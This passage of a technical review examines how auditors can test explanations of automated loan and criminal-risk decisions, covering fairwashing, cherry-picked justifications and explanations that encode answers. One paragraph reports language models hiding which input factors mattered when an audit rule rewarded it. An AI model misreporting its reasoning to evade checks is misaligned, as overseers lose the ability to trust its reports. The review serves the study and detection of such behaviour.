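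Finding no exceptions to a rule among 13 people is weak evidence that the rule holds generally. A rule that is wrong for 20 per cent of the population would still show no exceptions in about 5 per cent of random samples of 13. The search also selects rules because they have no exceptions, which favours rules that fit by chance. The auditor should therefore measure sufficiency on records that the search didn't use.

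*An Improved Summary–Explanation Method for Promoting Trust Through Greater Support* (2025) allows some exceptions so that rules can cover more people. For one applicant in the FICO data, allowing exceptions increased the number of people covered from 88 to 2,114, of whom 82 per cent had the same outcome as the applicant. An exact solver took about half an hour to find a rule without exceptions in roughly 10,000 records. When exceptions were allowed, it couldn't finish within two hours on 4,000 records or more, so the paper uses an approximate method that combines the results of many small searches.

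The paper also describes rules with no exceptions and at most four conditions as rare in complex datasets, which seems to conflict with Rudin and Shaposhnik's results. This may be partly because Rudin and Shaposhnik's rules describe a model's predictions, while the 2025 experiments appear to use records of who repaid. Of people with similar finances, some repay and others don't, so rules about repayment will have exceptions even if a model treats those people identically.

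### All possible inputs or the people who apply

The next table adapts an example from Cooper and Amgoud (2024), *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, to loan decisions. The bank approves anyone with high income and low debt, and anyone with a guarantor and savings.

| Applicant | High income | Low debt | Guarantor | Savings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | no | no | deny |
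| 2 | no | yes | no | yes | deny |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no | deny |
| 4 | no | no | yes | yes | approve |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | approve |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | yes | approve |

Over all possible inputs, applicant 5 has two logical reasons, "high income and low debt" and "guarantor and savings". In these six records, "high income" is enough by itself, because nobody has both high income and high debt. But of the 16 possible combinations of the four facts, eight include high income, and the bank would approve only five of those. If all the combinations were equally common, the sufficiency of "high income" would be 0.625 instead of 1.

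If high earners with high debt never apply, the shorter reason correctly predicts every real decision, and a second condition would only make it longer. The shorter reason stops working if the bank starts advertising to such people. It could also mislead applicant 5, who might still expect approval because of her income even if she later borrowed heavily and spent her savings.

Guarantees over all possible inputs cover combinations that can't exist, such as a 20-year-old who has held a job for 15 years. A reason may need extra conditions just to deal with these. Cooper and Amgoud therefore also define reasons that need to hold only for inputs that satisfy known constraints.

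Reasons that hold only in a dataset take much less computation to find. The number of steps grows with the number of records times the square of the number of features, and that product is only about five million for the FICO data. However, such reasons can conflict. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that classifies a mouse as a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle as not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so at least one reason must be wrong about it. Reasons guaranteed to hold over all possible inputs can't conflict.

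### What length people can use

Koriche and colleagues cite psychological studies suggesting that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory but can handle only four or five variables that interact. These limits are a reason to keep rules short, but the studies didn't test explanations of automated decisions.

In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) showed 123 online participants and five industry experts explanations of varying detail from a system that reasons about maritime patrols and weather. People generally preferred fuller explanations, but without the low-level logical steps. They gave lower ratings to explanations that included common knowledge or unnecessary background. The study measured satisfaction, not whether participants could use an explanation to predict another decision. A longer explanation may satisfy people more but be harder for them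 to check.

The number of conditions is also only a rough guide to how hard an explanation is to follow. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort needed to understand an explanation, but find that the formulas researchers use mostly measure the explanation's size. The stricter anchor for the man in farming had only three conditions, but one was about his survey weight, a number that statisticians assigned to his record and that he had probably never seen.

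The evidence doesn't support a single best length for explanations. For loan applicants, a limit of three or four conditions about familiar facts is a reasonable starting point. An auditor can test this limit by giving people an explanation and asking whether it applies to a second applicant.

### Decisions with no short faithful reason

Some decisions depend on too many facts for any short reason to be accurate. Suppose a bank checks 20 yes-or-no facts about each loan applicant and approves anyone with at least 11 in their favour. Each fact is independent of the others and favourable for half of all applicants. For an applicant with exactly 11 favourable facts, a reason that guarantees approval must list all 11. A reason that lists three has a sufficiency of 0.69, and a reason must list seven to reach 0.95.

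In the extreme case, the bank approves people with an odd number of favourable facts. Any reason that leaves out even one fact has a sufficiency of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Koriche and colleagues use the same construction in a proof to make features useless to any explanation shorter than a certain length.

Rudin and Shaposhnik accept that some cases are harder to summarise and recommend human judgement for them. The provider could give a longer reason, give a short one and state how many exceptions it has, or leave the decision unexplained. It could also use a different form of explanation, such as the one Koriche and colleagues propose, a list of at most k weights that must add up to the model's output. If the provider shows each feature's contribution, such a list avoids the inconsistency of shortened SHAP lists.

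The short list can still be a poor guide to how the classifier treats other people. To limit this error, Koriche and colleagues compare the list's predictions with the classifier's output on artificial cases around the applicant. They prove that the error among cases with the same weighted total as the applicant is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the prediction error across all the artificial cases. Here k is the number of weights, and σ controls how closely the artificial cases resemble the applicant. With three weights and a prediction error of 0.02, the bound is 0.16 if all inputs are equally likely (σ = 0) and about 0.023 if σ = 3. The bound doesn't cover real applicants, so the auditor still has to check those.

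### Fixing the limit before computing the scores

The auditor should fix the length limit first, because a provider can improve one score at the expense of another. Adding conditions can raise sufficiency, but it also tends to raise uniqueness. Leaving difficult cases unexplained raises sufficiency too, but lowers the share justified. Vaguer reasons lower uniqueness and let the provider explain more decisions, but have more exceptions. The auditor can take the following steps:

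1. Set the maximum number of conditions according to what recipients can use, and rule out conditions that are too narrow, such as an income of exactly $31,247.
2. Set a minimum sufficiency. If no reason within the length limit reaches it, the provider leaves the decision unexplained.
3. Compute sufficiency on cases that the provider didn't use to find the reasons, and keep unexplained cases in the comparison groups.
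4. Report the share justified, sufficiency and uniqueness together, and repeat the calculation for other limits to show what the choice costs.

Consistency adds little here, because it is 1 whenever every reason has a sufficiency above one half. The next table gives invented results for a bank with 1,000 decisions and a minimum sufficiency of 0.9. Zhou and Joachims similarly compared justifications with two and three features.

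| Maximum conditions | Share justified | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Allowing a third condition gives 170 more people a reason, and few explanations are unique. With six conditions, everyone gets a reason and sufficiency is almost perfect, but 61 per cent of explanations occur only once. If the auditor had set the limit at three conditions, the bank couldn't have presented 0.99 as its score.

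## Testing a provider that chooses its justifications to defend itself

A length limit stops a provider from defending itself with long explanations, but the provider can still choose among short ones. Zhou and Joachims built their simulation to test how much freedom this leaves the provider.

### Four classifiers and one set of records

The Broward County records cover defendants from 2013 and 2014. ProPublica, an American news organisation, collected them to investigate COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Zhou and Joachims started with 7,214 people and removed ordinary traffic offences, cases without a COMPAS score, and cases where the charge and the arrest were more than 30 days apart. Of the remaining 6,172 cases, 4,937 were reference records for finding justifications. The other 1,235 were test cases, whose decisions the provider had to defend.

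Four classifiers rated each test case as low or high risk:

- The original classifier used COMPAS's own ratings, reduced to two levels.
- The racist classifier ranked defendants by race and rated them by their place in the ranking, with the same share of high-risk ratings as the original.
- The oracle rated people high-risk if they did in fact reoffend within two years, and low-risk otherwise.
- The random classifier assigned ratings by chance, again with the same share of high-risk ratings as the original.

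The oracle requires knowledge of the future, so no real classifier could match it. The oracle shows how well the justifications fit decisions that are always right.

### How the provider finds a justification

Every justification has the form "people with certain characteristics are significantly more (or less) likely to reoffend than arrested people overall". It can name at most two features in one version of the experiment and three in another. The provider may use only six features: the numbers of juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours, other juvenile convictions and earlier convictions of all kinds; whether the current charge is a felony or a misdemeanour; and the description of the charge. It may not use race, sex or age, because citing them would look unethical or illegal.

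For each combination of values, the provider finds the matching people in the reference records and calculates what share of them reoffended. It then computes a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with that result. The group's reoffending rate counts as significantly different if this interval doesn't overlap the interval for the reference records as a whole.

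In the full dataset, 45.5 per cent of defendants reoffended within two years, according to Responsibly's *Demo*, which reruns ProPublica's analysis on the same 6,172 cases. At that rate, the interval for 4,937 people runs from about 44 to 47 per cent. Suppose 200 of them have the same charge and number of earlier convictions, and 60 per cent of those 200 reoffended. Their interval runs from about 53 to 67 per cent, so the provider can use the claim to defend a high-risk rating.

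### How many decisions the provider can defend

If defendants never compare their cases, the provider needs only one supporting justification for each. The table shows how often it had one when justifications could name up to two features.

| Classifier | Justification available for either rating | Only for the rating given | Only for the opposite rating | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 846 | 284 | 105 | 91.5% |
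| Racist | 846 | 243 | 146 | 88.2% |
| Oracle | 846 | 286 | 103 | 91.7% |
| Random | 846 | 182 | 207 | 83.2% |

The provider could defend 88 per cent of the racist classifier's decisions without mentioning race. For 846 of the 1,235 defendants, or 68 per cent, it could justify either rating. The count of 846 is the same for every classifier because it depends only on the defendants' records.

The classifiers differ only on the other 389 people, whose records supported one rating but not the other. The original classifier gave the supported rating to 73 per cent of them, the racist one to 62 per cent and the random one to 47 per cent. The share justified makes these differences look smaller because it also counts the 846 people for whom either rating could be justified. On these records, even the worst possible classifier would score 68 per cent. Tossing a fair coin for each person would score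 84 per cent on average, only about four points below the racist classifier's 88 per cent.

A low share of justified decisions is a warning sign, but an auditor needs to know what counts as low. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou and Joachims point out that outsiders may have no automatic way to generate justifications, and so no upper or lower bound to compare the share with. An auditor who has the records and knows what form and fields the justifications may use could find these bounds by repeating the provider's search.

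The auditor should also look at who received no justification. Under the racist classifier, these are the 146 people for whom every significant comparison pointed to the opposite rating. If most of them were Black defendants with light records and high-risk ratings, or white defendants with heavy records and low-risk ratings, the auditor would have a strong reason to investigate. Zhou and Joachims don't break this group down by race, so their results don't show how well this check would work.

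### Why there is nearly always a justification

A test at the 5 per cent level finds a difference about one time in 20 when there isn't one. Someone who runs many tests and reports only a successful one can therefore make a chance finding look like evidence. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and the simulated provider exploits it. The defendant sees a single test and doesn't know how many others the provider tried, so Zhou and Joachims don't correct for the number of tests.

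That number could be very large. In a version of the data on OpenML, a repository of datasets, the three juvenile counts take 9, 10 and 8 values, the number of earlier convictions takes 36, and the level of the charge takes two. A larger version on Hugging Face, another repository, has 513 charge descriptions. These values allow at most about 35,000 combinations of one or two features, and about 735,000 of up to three. Most combinations never occur in the reference records, and many of the rest match only a few people.

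The provider can base a justification on even a tiny group. If a group has five members and all five reoffended, the confidence interval for its reoffending rate starts at 48 per cent, just above the interval for everyone. Five people picked at random would all have reoffended about 2 per cent of the time, so a provider that searched 1,000 groups of five could expect to find about 20 significant claims by luck.

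But luck can't explain the whole result. With up to two features, only 21 possible claims describe any one defendant, six naming a single feature and 15 naming a pair. Suppose none of the features were related to reoffending, and each claim had a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing significant in each direction. If the 21 tests were independent, about 17 per cent of defendants would have justifications for both ratings. The tests aren't independent, because the groups overlap, but the figure still could not exceed 21 × 2.5 per cent on average, or about 53 per cent, which is below the actual figure of 68 per cent.

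Many of the justifications must therefore reflect real differences that point in opposite directions. In an invented example, 3,000 of the people in the reference records faced a felony charge and 55 per cent of them reoffended, while 900 had exactly one earlier conviction and 32 per cent of them reoffended. For a defendant with a felony charge and one earlier conviction, the provider could truthfully cite the charge to defend a high-risk rating or the short record to defend a low-risk one.

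### What a correction would repair

The simplest remedy for multiple comparisons is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent level by the number of tests. For 35,000 tests, the level would be about 0.00014 per cent. A group in which everyone reoffended would then need at least 20 members, instead of five, to count as significant. The correction would remove nearly all the chance findings.

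The correction would not remove the large, real differences. In the invented example, the corrected intervals would be about 51 to 59 per cent for people with a felony charge, 25 to 40 per cent for people with one earlier conviction, and 42 to 49 per cent for everyone. Both claims would still pass, so the provider could still choose between them.

Zhou and Joachims didn't repeat the experiment with a correction, so nobody knows how far the 68 per cent would fall. Allowing a third feature raised the number of possible claims about each defendant from 21 to 41, but the number of people with a justification for either rating rose only from 846 to 850. If most of the 846 were due to chance, one might expect a bigger increase. This evidence is weak, though, because a third feature also makes the groups smaller, and smaller groups are less likely to reach significance.

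An auditor who applies a correction should work out the number of possible tests from the permitted fields instead of accepting the provider's count. Even then, the correction would only make the claims about reoffending more reliable, and those claims still wouldn't be about the classifier.

### When the provider may stay silent

The provider has to commit to one justification for each person, so an auditor who collects all the cases can look for conflicts between them. The simulated provider knows which measures the auditor will use. For each person, it considers the justifications that support the decision and picks the one that conflicts with the fewest of the classifier's decisions on the reference records. It doesn't know the other test cases when it chooses.

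In one variant, the provider stays silent if no justification supports its decision. The next table gives the results for up to two and up to three features.

| Classifier | Share justified, 2 features | 3 features | Sufficiency, 2 features | 3 features | Uniqueness, 2 features | 3 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 91.6% | 0.667 | 0.671 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| Racist | 88.2% | 88.3% | 0.612 | 0.617 | 0.026 | 0.048 |
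| Oracle | 91.7% | 91.7% | 0.665 | 0.668 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Random | 83.2% | 83.5% | 0.493 | 0.498 | 0.031 | 0.051 |

The table omits consistency because it was 1 for every classifier. Each justification is a claim that the people it applies to reoffend either more or less often than average, and the provider uses it only when that claim matches the rating. Two people with the same justification must therefore have the same rating. This would be true even if ratings were assigned at random, so a perfect consistency score here is no evidence of good faith.

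Sufficiency is lower because many justifications also apply to people with the opposite rating. For example, the provider might cite a felony charge to defend one man's high-risk rating, but cite short records to defend the low-risk ratings of other people charged with felonies.

Allowing a third feature hardly improved the justifications. The share justified rose by at most 0.3 percentage points and sufficiency by at most 0.006, while uniqueness nearly doubled for three of the four classifiers. Under the original classifier, the number of people with a justification that nobody else received rose from 25 to 47. An auditor choosing a limit for this provider would have little reason to allow the third feature.

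### Comparing sufficiency with chance

Chance agreement depends on the share of people rated high-risk, which Zhou and Joachims don't report. Responsibly lists 3,421 COMPAS ratings of "low", 1,607 of "medium" and 1,144 of "high" in the full dataset. If "high-risk" covers both medium and high, the share is 44.6 per cent, and chance agreement is 0.446² + 0.554² = 0.506. If it covers only "high", the share is 18.5 per cent and chance agreement is 0.698. The random classifier's ratings don't depend on anyone's record, so its sufficiency should be close to chance agreement. It was 0.493, so "high-risk" must include the medium ratings.

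The last column of the table gives each score (for up to two features) as a proportion of the distance from chance agreement to a perfect score of 1.

| Classifier | Sufficiency | Chance agreement | Distance from chance to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.667 | 0.506 | 33% |
| Racist | 0.612 | 0.506 | 21% |
| Oracle | 0.665 | 0.504 | 32% |
| Random | 0.493 | 0.506 | −3% |

These baselines come from the full dataset, so they may differ slightly from those for the test cases. The random classifier's shortfall of 0.013 gives a rough idea of the resulting error. The gap of 0.056 between the original and racist classifiers is about four times as large, so it is probably real. But Zhou and Joachims report only one split of the data and no margins of error.

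The oracle is never wrong, but it scores only 0.665 because a justification only has to show a difference from the average. Suppose half the people in a large group reoffended, compared with 45.5 per cent overall. The difference is significant, so the provider can use it to defend a high-risk rating. But the oracle rated the other half of the group low-risk, so the local sufficiency of that justification is only 0.5. No classifier could raise this score without making mistakes about who will reoffend.

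The racist classifier scores above chance because race is correlated with reoffending in these records. According to Responsibly, 52 per cent of the Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of the white ones. Zhou and Joachims don't say which race their classifier ranked as the highest risk, but the results fit a ranking with Black defendants at the top. If it ranked them that way, Black defendants would have received all or nearly all of the high-risk ratings, since they made up 51 per cent of the dataset. The ratings would then partly match defendants' criminal records, even though the classifier didn't use those records.

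### When the provider must always answer

In the other variant, the provider has to justify every decision. If no justification supports a decision, the provider gives one that opposes it, choosing the one that conflicts with the fewest decisions. It might tell a man rated high-risk that people like him reoffend less often than average.

| Classifier | Consistency, 2 features | 3 features | Sufficiency, 2 features | 3 features | Uniqueness, 2 features | 3 features |
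|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.905 | 0.989 | 0.648 | 0.651 | 0.021 | 0.039 |
| Racist | 0.894 | 0.989 | 0.595 | 0.601 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| Oracle | 0.907 | 0.988 | 0.645 | 0.648 | 0.019 | 0.036 |
| Random | 0.855 | 0.986 | 0.493 | 0.498 | 0.026 | 0.043 |

The share justified is now 100 per cent for every classifier, so an auditor can no longer use it as a warning. The auditor can recover the lost information by counting the justifications that point the opposite way from the decision. With two features, there are 105 of these under the original classifier, 146 under the racist one and 207 under the random one.

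Consistency can now fall below 1, because an opposing justification for one person may be a supporting one for someone else. With two features, this happens often enough to separate the random classifier from the rest. With three, the difference almost disappears and even the random classifier reaches 0.986, probably because narrower justifications make it easier to avoid giving the same one to people with opposite ratings. The random classifier's sufficiency stays at the level of chance, but an auditor who relied on consistency could easily mistake its arbitrary ratings for principled ones.

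### Whether a threshold can expose the provider

Zhou and Joachims conclude that no intuitive threshold reveals whether a provider is covering up discrimination. The most obvious candidate, a sufficiency threshold of 0.5, would flag only the random classifier. The racist classifier passes, and it also has low uniqueness and high consistency.

A threshold of 0.64 would separate the racist classifier from the original and the oracle, but nobody would have known to choose it without seeing the results. An auditor who applied the same threshold to the film-review experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues would also have failed the anchors, although nobody had designed them to mislead. The anchors' estimated sufficiency was 0.61, almost the same as that of the racist classifier's justifications, though the two figures aren't fully comparable because the film-review estimate is too low on average.

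The racist classifier did score differently from the original. Its sufficiency was lower and its uniqueness higher in both variants and for both length limits, and the share of decisions justified was also lower whenever the provider could stay silent. But an outsider doesn't have the original classifier's scores to compare with. To get a comparison, the auditor would have to run the provider's justification procedure on a different set of decisions. Zhou and Joachims add that this would reveal more about the procedure than about the classifier, and they prefer to audit decisions and outcomes directly.

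The original classifier is also a doubtful standard of fairness, because ProPublica had accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants. The gap between the two classifiers therefore shows the effect of replacing contested ratings with openly racist ones, not the difference between a fair classifier and an unfair one.

Zhou and Joachims' results rule out a universal threshold for their measures, but a threshold might still work for one kind of decision, with a fixed form of explanation and a known level of chance agreement. Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves several choices open, and that a concrete setting can narrow them.

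### What an honest explainer would have scored

Zhou and Joachims say that an auditor can't tell whether conflicts arise because the provider is hiding something or because honest explanations have to be simple. Testing this would require an honest explainer, which their experiment doesn't include. The same defensive procedure chose the justifications for all four classifiers and in an extra comparison where the justifications could mention race. The experiment therefore shows how the scores change with the classifier, but not with the provider's motives.

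The missing test would keep the original classifier, the six fields and the length limit, but choose the reasons that best predict the classifier's own ratings. If these reasons scored 0.90 for sufficiency, an auditor could reasonably suspect a provider that scored 0.67. If they scored 0.70, simplicity would account for most of the conflicts, and the case against a threshold would be much stronger. Zhou and Joachims list comparing malicious and good-faith explanations as future work.

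A more capable self-interested provider could probably also score higher than the simulated one. Zhou and Joachims acknowledge that their form of explanation is not state of the art. Their provider can choose only among claims about reoffending, and it selects each one independently of the others. Rudin and Shaposhnik search for short rules that have no exceptions among a model's own predictions. A provider that ran such a search on innocuous features might reach a much higher sufficiency.

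All the results also come from one dataset with only six permitted fields. Zhou and Joachims expect that a provider with more fields could justify an even larger share of decisions, but they didn't test this. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept over 40 per cent more reoffenders in this two-year dataset than it should have. Removing the extra reoffenders would lower the overall reoffending rate from 45.5 to about 37 per cent. This would change the oracle's ratings and the reference rates behind every justification, but not necessarily the overall pattern.

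Good scores also seem to be weak evidence of honesty for another form of explanation, simple models that approximate a classifier's decisions. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that simple models built to make a classifier look fairer matched its decisions nearly as often as models built without that aim.

### Later work on self-interested explainers

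No one appears to have published a replication of Zhou and Joachims' experiment on other data. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) come closest to extending it in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. They call a counterfactual cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the criterion the provider was supposed to use.

In one of their examples, the model rejects a loan application from a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The counterfactual with the fewest changes is a man with an income of €28,000, which reveals that the decision depends on gender. A provider that wants to hide this can look at all the candidates first and then announce that it ranks them by overall distance. The top counterfactual then becomes a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. Fewest changes and overall distance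 are both standard criteria, so the choice looks innocent.

Unlike Zhou and Joachims, Hinns and colleagues compared cherry-picked explanations with a baseline that was not cherry-picked. They considered auditors with full access to the provider's procedure, partial access, or only the explanations. In practice, even auditors with full access had an extremely limited ability to detect cherry-picking. Cherry-picking often affected common measures of quality, such as how close a counterfactual is to the original case, less than ordinary variation among valid counterfactuals did. This supports the doubts about thresholds, although these measures differ from consistency and sufficiency.

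*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a theoretical result that limits what an audit can guarantee. If an explanation method meets certain natural conditions, someone can construct datasets and classifiers on which it can't distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. The survey doesn't treat this as a reason to stop auditing, since an audit can still catch providers whose classifiers don't have this special construction.

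Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, study how the choice of what to check affects an explainer's incentives. In their setting, a language model reports how much each factor in its input influenced its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor replaces a factor several times, records how often the answer changes, and penalises the model by the squared difference between this frequency and its report. If the true influence is Δ, the report is p and the auditor makes n replacements, the expected penalty for a factor the auditor checks is

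(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

An honest report removes the first term of the penalty but not the second, which comes from random variation. With Δ = 0.5 and three replacements, an honest report still receives a penalty of 0.083. If the auditor checks factors in proportion to their reported importance, a model can avoid the penalty by reporting that nothing mattered, since the auditor then checks nothing. If every factor has a fixed chance of being checked, the second term no longer depends on the report, and honesty gives the lowest expected penalty. Zhang and colleagues show that assigning even a small share of the checks this way makes honesty better than reporting that nothing mattered. In an experiment where five commercial language models were told the payoffs, they almost always switched between hiding factors and reporting them truthfully when the audit rule changed.

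The silent provider in Zhou and Joachims' simulation has a similar incentive, since leaving its hardest decisions unexplained keeps them out of the sufficiency score. Checking a random sample of the unexplained decisions would weaken this incentive.

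## Explanations that pass the measures without giving the reason

A provider can score well on consistency, sufficiency or uniqueness with explanations that omit the reasons for its decisions. Each measure detects some of these explanations, but one kind passes all three.

### Four ways to explain the same eight loans

In the example of eight loan applications, the bank denied all four applicants from the North and approved all four from the South. Suppose its classifier uses only the postcode. The table gives scores for three bad explanations and for the one based on the real reason. As before, each case counts as one of its own matches.

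| Explanation | Consistency | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "has a name" for every denial, "has an account" for every approval | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| the applicant's entire file | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the applicant's branch office | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the applicant's postcode | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bank denied every applicant given the reason "has a name" and approved every applicant given the reason "has an account", so consistency is perfect. But all eight applicants have both a name and an account, so each reason also applies to the half who got the opposite decision. Sufficiency is therefore only 0.5, the level of chance agreement.

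No two real files are alike, so an explanation that repeats an applicant's whole file applies only to that applicant. An auditor who sees a uniqueness of 1 can tell that the perfect scores for consistency and sufficiency come from comparing each applicant with herself.

An unfaithful explanation is harder to detect when it cites the branch office. Suppose everyone in the North banks at Station Road and everyone in the South at Mill Lane. "Your account is at Station Road" then applies to exactly the four people the bank denied, and all four receive it. The scores are identical to those for the postcode, although the classifier never used the branch. Lack of repetition was the problem with codes that never recur, but here each explanation occurs four times. More cases won't reveal the error as long as branch and postcode always match.

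A near-perfect match between branch and area is almost as difficult. Suppose 10 of each branch's 500 applicants live in the other area, and the bank gives everyone their branch as the reason. Sufficiency is then 0.98² + 0.02², or about 0.96. An honest explanation that left out a minor factor could easily score the same.

The auditor therefore can't tell from observed decisions alone which of several coinciding facts the classifier used. It might have used postcode, branch or something missing from the records, such as ethnicity, if that also differed between the two areas. To find out, the auditor would need the classifier's decision on an application where these facts don't coincide.

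### Reasons that work as a code

"Has a name" is a label-encoding explanation, meaning that the bank's choice of this explanation reveals the decision even though having a name played no part in it. The bank could convey the same information by using the letters A and B instead.

Machine-learning researchers found such codes when they trained explanation systems automatically. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined systems of two models trained together. A selector picks a few features of each input, and a predictor must predict the answer from those features alone. With one such method, L2X, the predictor recognised handwritten digits with 96 per cent accuracy from a single pixel. The brightness of one pixel can't identify a digit that accurately. The selector had already identified the digit from the whole image, and the position of the pixel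 it picked encoded the answer for the predictor.

Jethani and colleagues prove that training can favour explanations that encode the answer. If the input fully determines the answer, and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the best solution under a penalty on extra features selects at most one feature. Penalising longer explanations can therefore produce such a code even if nobody intends it.

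*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition of encoding. In one of its examples, a system that diagnoses pneumonia gives the patient's height as its explanation when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't. Neither fact indicates pneumonia, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict the diagnosis from which one is given.

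By their definition, an explanation encodes if the fact that the system chose it carries information about the decision beyond the values it states. They define this for explanations that select features, but it carries over to stated reasons. A reason π encodes if, for some decision d,

P( f(x) = d, given that e(x) = π ) ≠ P( f(x) = d, given that A(x, π) )

The left side covers the people who received the reason, and the right side covers everyone it applies to. Consistency and sufficiency use the same two groups. For "has a name", the probability of denial is 1 on the left and 0.5 on the right. For "your account is at Station Road", it is 1 on both sides, so this reason doesn't encode anything, and a test for encoding won't detect it.

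This definition also covers reasons that played a part in the decision. For "low income" in the original loan example, the probability of denial is 1 on the left side and 0.75 on the right, because the unmentioned postcode influenced who received that reason. The justifications in the COMPAS simulation also encode the decision, and those for the random classifier, where sufficiency was no better than chance, did little else.

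An auditor can check for encoding by comparing the two probabilities for each stated reason. A large gap means something outside the stated reason influenced who received it. An honest provider with a tight length limit will often have such gaps, so a gap is evidence of an omission but not of bad faith.

### Scoring explanations without rewarding the code

Jethani and colleagues proposed a score called EVAL-X, which measures how well a separate evaluator model predicts the answer from the features an explanation names. The evaluator is trained on randomly chosen subsets of features, so it can't learn to infer the answer from which features were chosen. It predicts from their values alone, much as the sufficiency measure does.

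Puli and colleagues found a gap in this defence. Their example, put in terms of loans, is a bank that considers income for employees and savings for the self-employed, and follows the relevant fact in nine decisions out of ten. Half the applicants are self-employed, half have a high income and half have high savings, and the three are independent. The bank's explanation names the relevant fact but not the employment status that made it relevant. Of the applicants given the explanation "high income", 90 per cent get the loan. Of all applicants with a high income, only 70 per cent do, because the self-employed among them have an even chance of approval.

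EVAL-X is the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigns to the actual decision, so values closer to zero are better. The bank's encoding explanation scores about −0.44. Always citing employment status avoids encoding, but employment status alone doesn't predict the decision, so this explanation scores −0.69. If explanations may name only one fact, the encoding explanation gets the best possible score. Puli and colleagues prove that without a length limit, the best explanation under EVAL-X never encodes, but this example shows that a limit can reverse that result.

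Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about the decision in the choice of explanation, given the stated values)

With a large enough weight α, an explanation that encodes scores lower on STRIPE-X than one that doesn't. One test used pictures made of four patches, two with animals and two with colours. The colour determined which animal patch decided whether the label was "dog". An explanation that showed only the deciding patch scored −0.41 on EVAL-X, better than the −0.61 for one that always showed the same patch. STRIPE-X reversed the order, with scores of −0.87 and −0.61 respectively. It also detected encoding in REAL-X, a method that Jethani and colleagues had designed to avoid it. Limited to one patch, REAL-X showed the relevant animal for every picture and left out the colour.

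STRIPE-X relies on trained models to estimate its terms, and Puli and colleagues warn that errors in these models can produce wrong rankings. If α is large and the models overestimate the penalty, a genuine explanation can get a very poor score.

An explanation can also pass EVAL-X by naming things that generally go with the decision. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) explained film-review ratings by highlighting the ten words in each review that were most typical of the predicted rating. They used the classifier's prediction but no information about how the classifier had reached it. Given these words, the evaluator was right 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent for the classifier on full reviews. This drop of 8.8 points is smaller than the ten-point drop they took as a sign of encoding.

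Such words would probably score well on audit sufficiency too, since reviews containing "masterpiece" are mostly positive. Like the branch office, they fit the decisions for reasons that may be unrelated to the classifier.

### Testing the metrics on graph networks

To test a faithfulness metric, researchers need explanations they know to be bad. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) produced some in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*. They worked with graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A self-explaining graph network selects part of the graph as its explanation and then computes its prediction from that part.

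One dataset from Azzolin and colleagues contains graphs of red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node in each graph. The task is to tell whether there are more blue nodes than red. A network can count the red and blue nodes while choosing its explanation, select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise, and then predict the answer from the selected node's colour. The prediction depends on the explanation, but the explanation leaves out the red and blue nodes that determined the answer. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several network designs can reach perfect accuracy this way.

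They trained three kinds of network to predict accurately while presenting irrelevant nodes as the explanation. Besides the coloured graphs, they used images of digits, molecules and short texts. The explanations were background patches for the digits, common atoms for the molecules, and a comma or full stop for the texts. Nearly all the networks were about as accurate as normally trained ones.

Seven existing metrics and a new one were then tested on whether they rejected these explanations. Each was allowed up to 50 changes per graph, except for metrics that make a single fixed change. A metric that tests whether the explanation is sufficient changes the rest of the graph and rejects the explanation if the prediction changes. One that tests whether it is necessary changes the explanation itself and rejects it if the prediction stays the same. The table gives the percentage of explanations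 rejected, as a range across the three networks. Higher is better except in the last column, which covers explanations that contained everything relevant and so were wrongly rejected.

| What the metric changes | Coloured graphs | Digits | Molecules | Texts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes everything outside the explanation | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 | 1–22 |
| Removes random links outside it | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 | 0–15 |
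| Replaces the rest with part of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 | 35–93 |
| Removes the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 | not tested |
| Removes a set number of links inside it | – | 44–55 | 53–57 | – | not tested |
| Removes each link inside it with a set probability | – | 61–75 | 61–65 | – | not tested |
| Alters the importance scores of all nodes | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 | 7–93 |
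| New test: removes random nodes and links outside it | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 | 1–7 |

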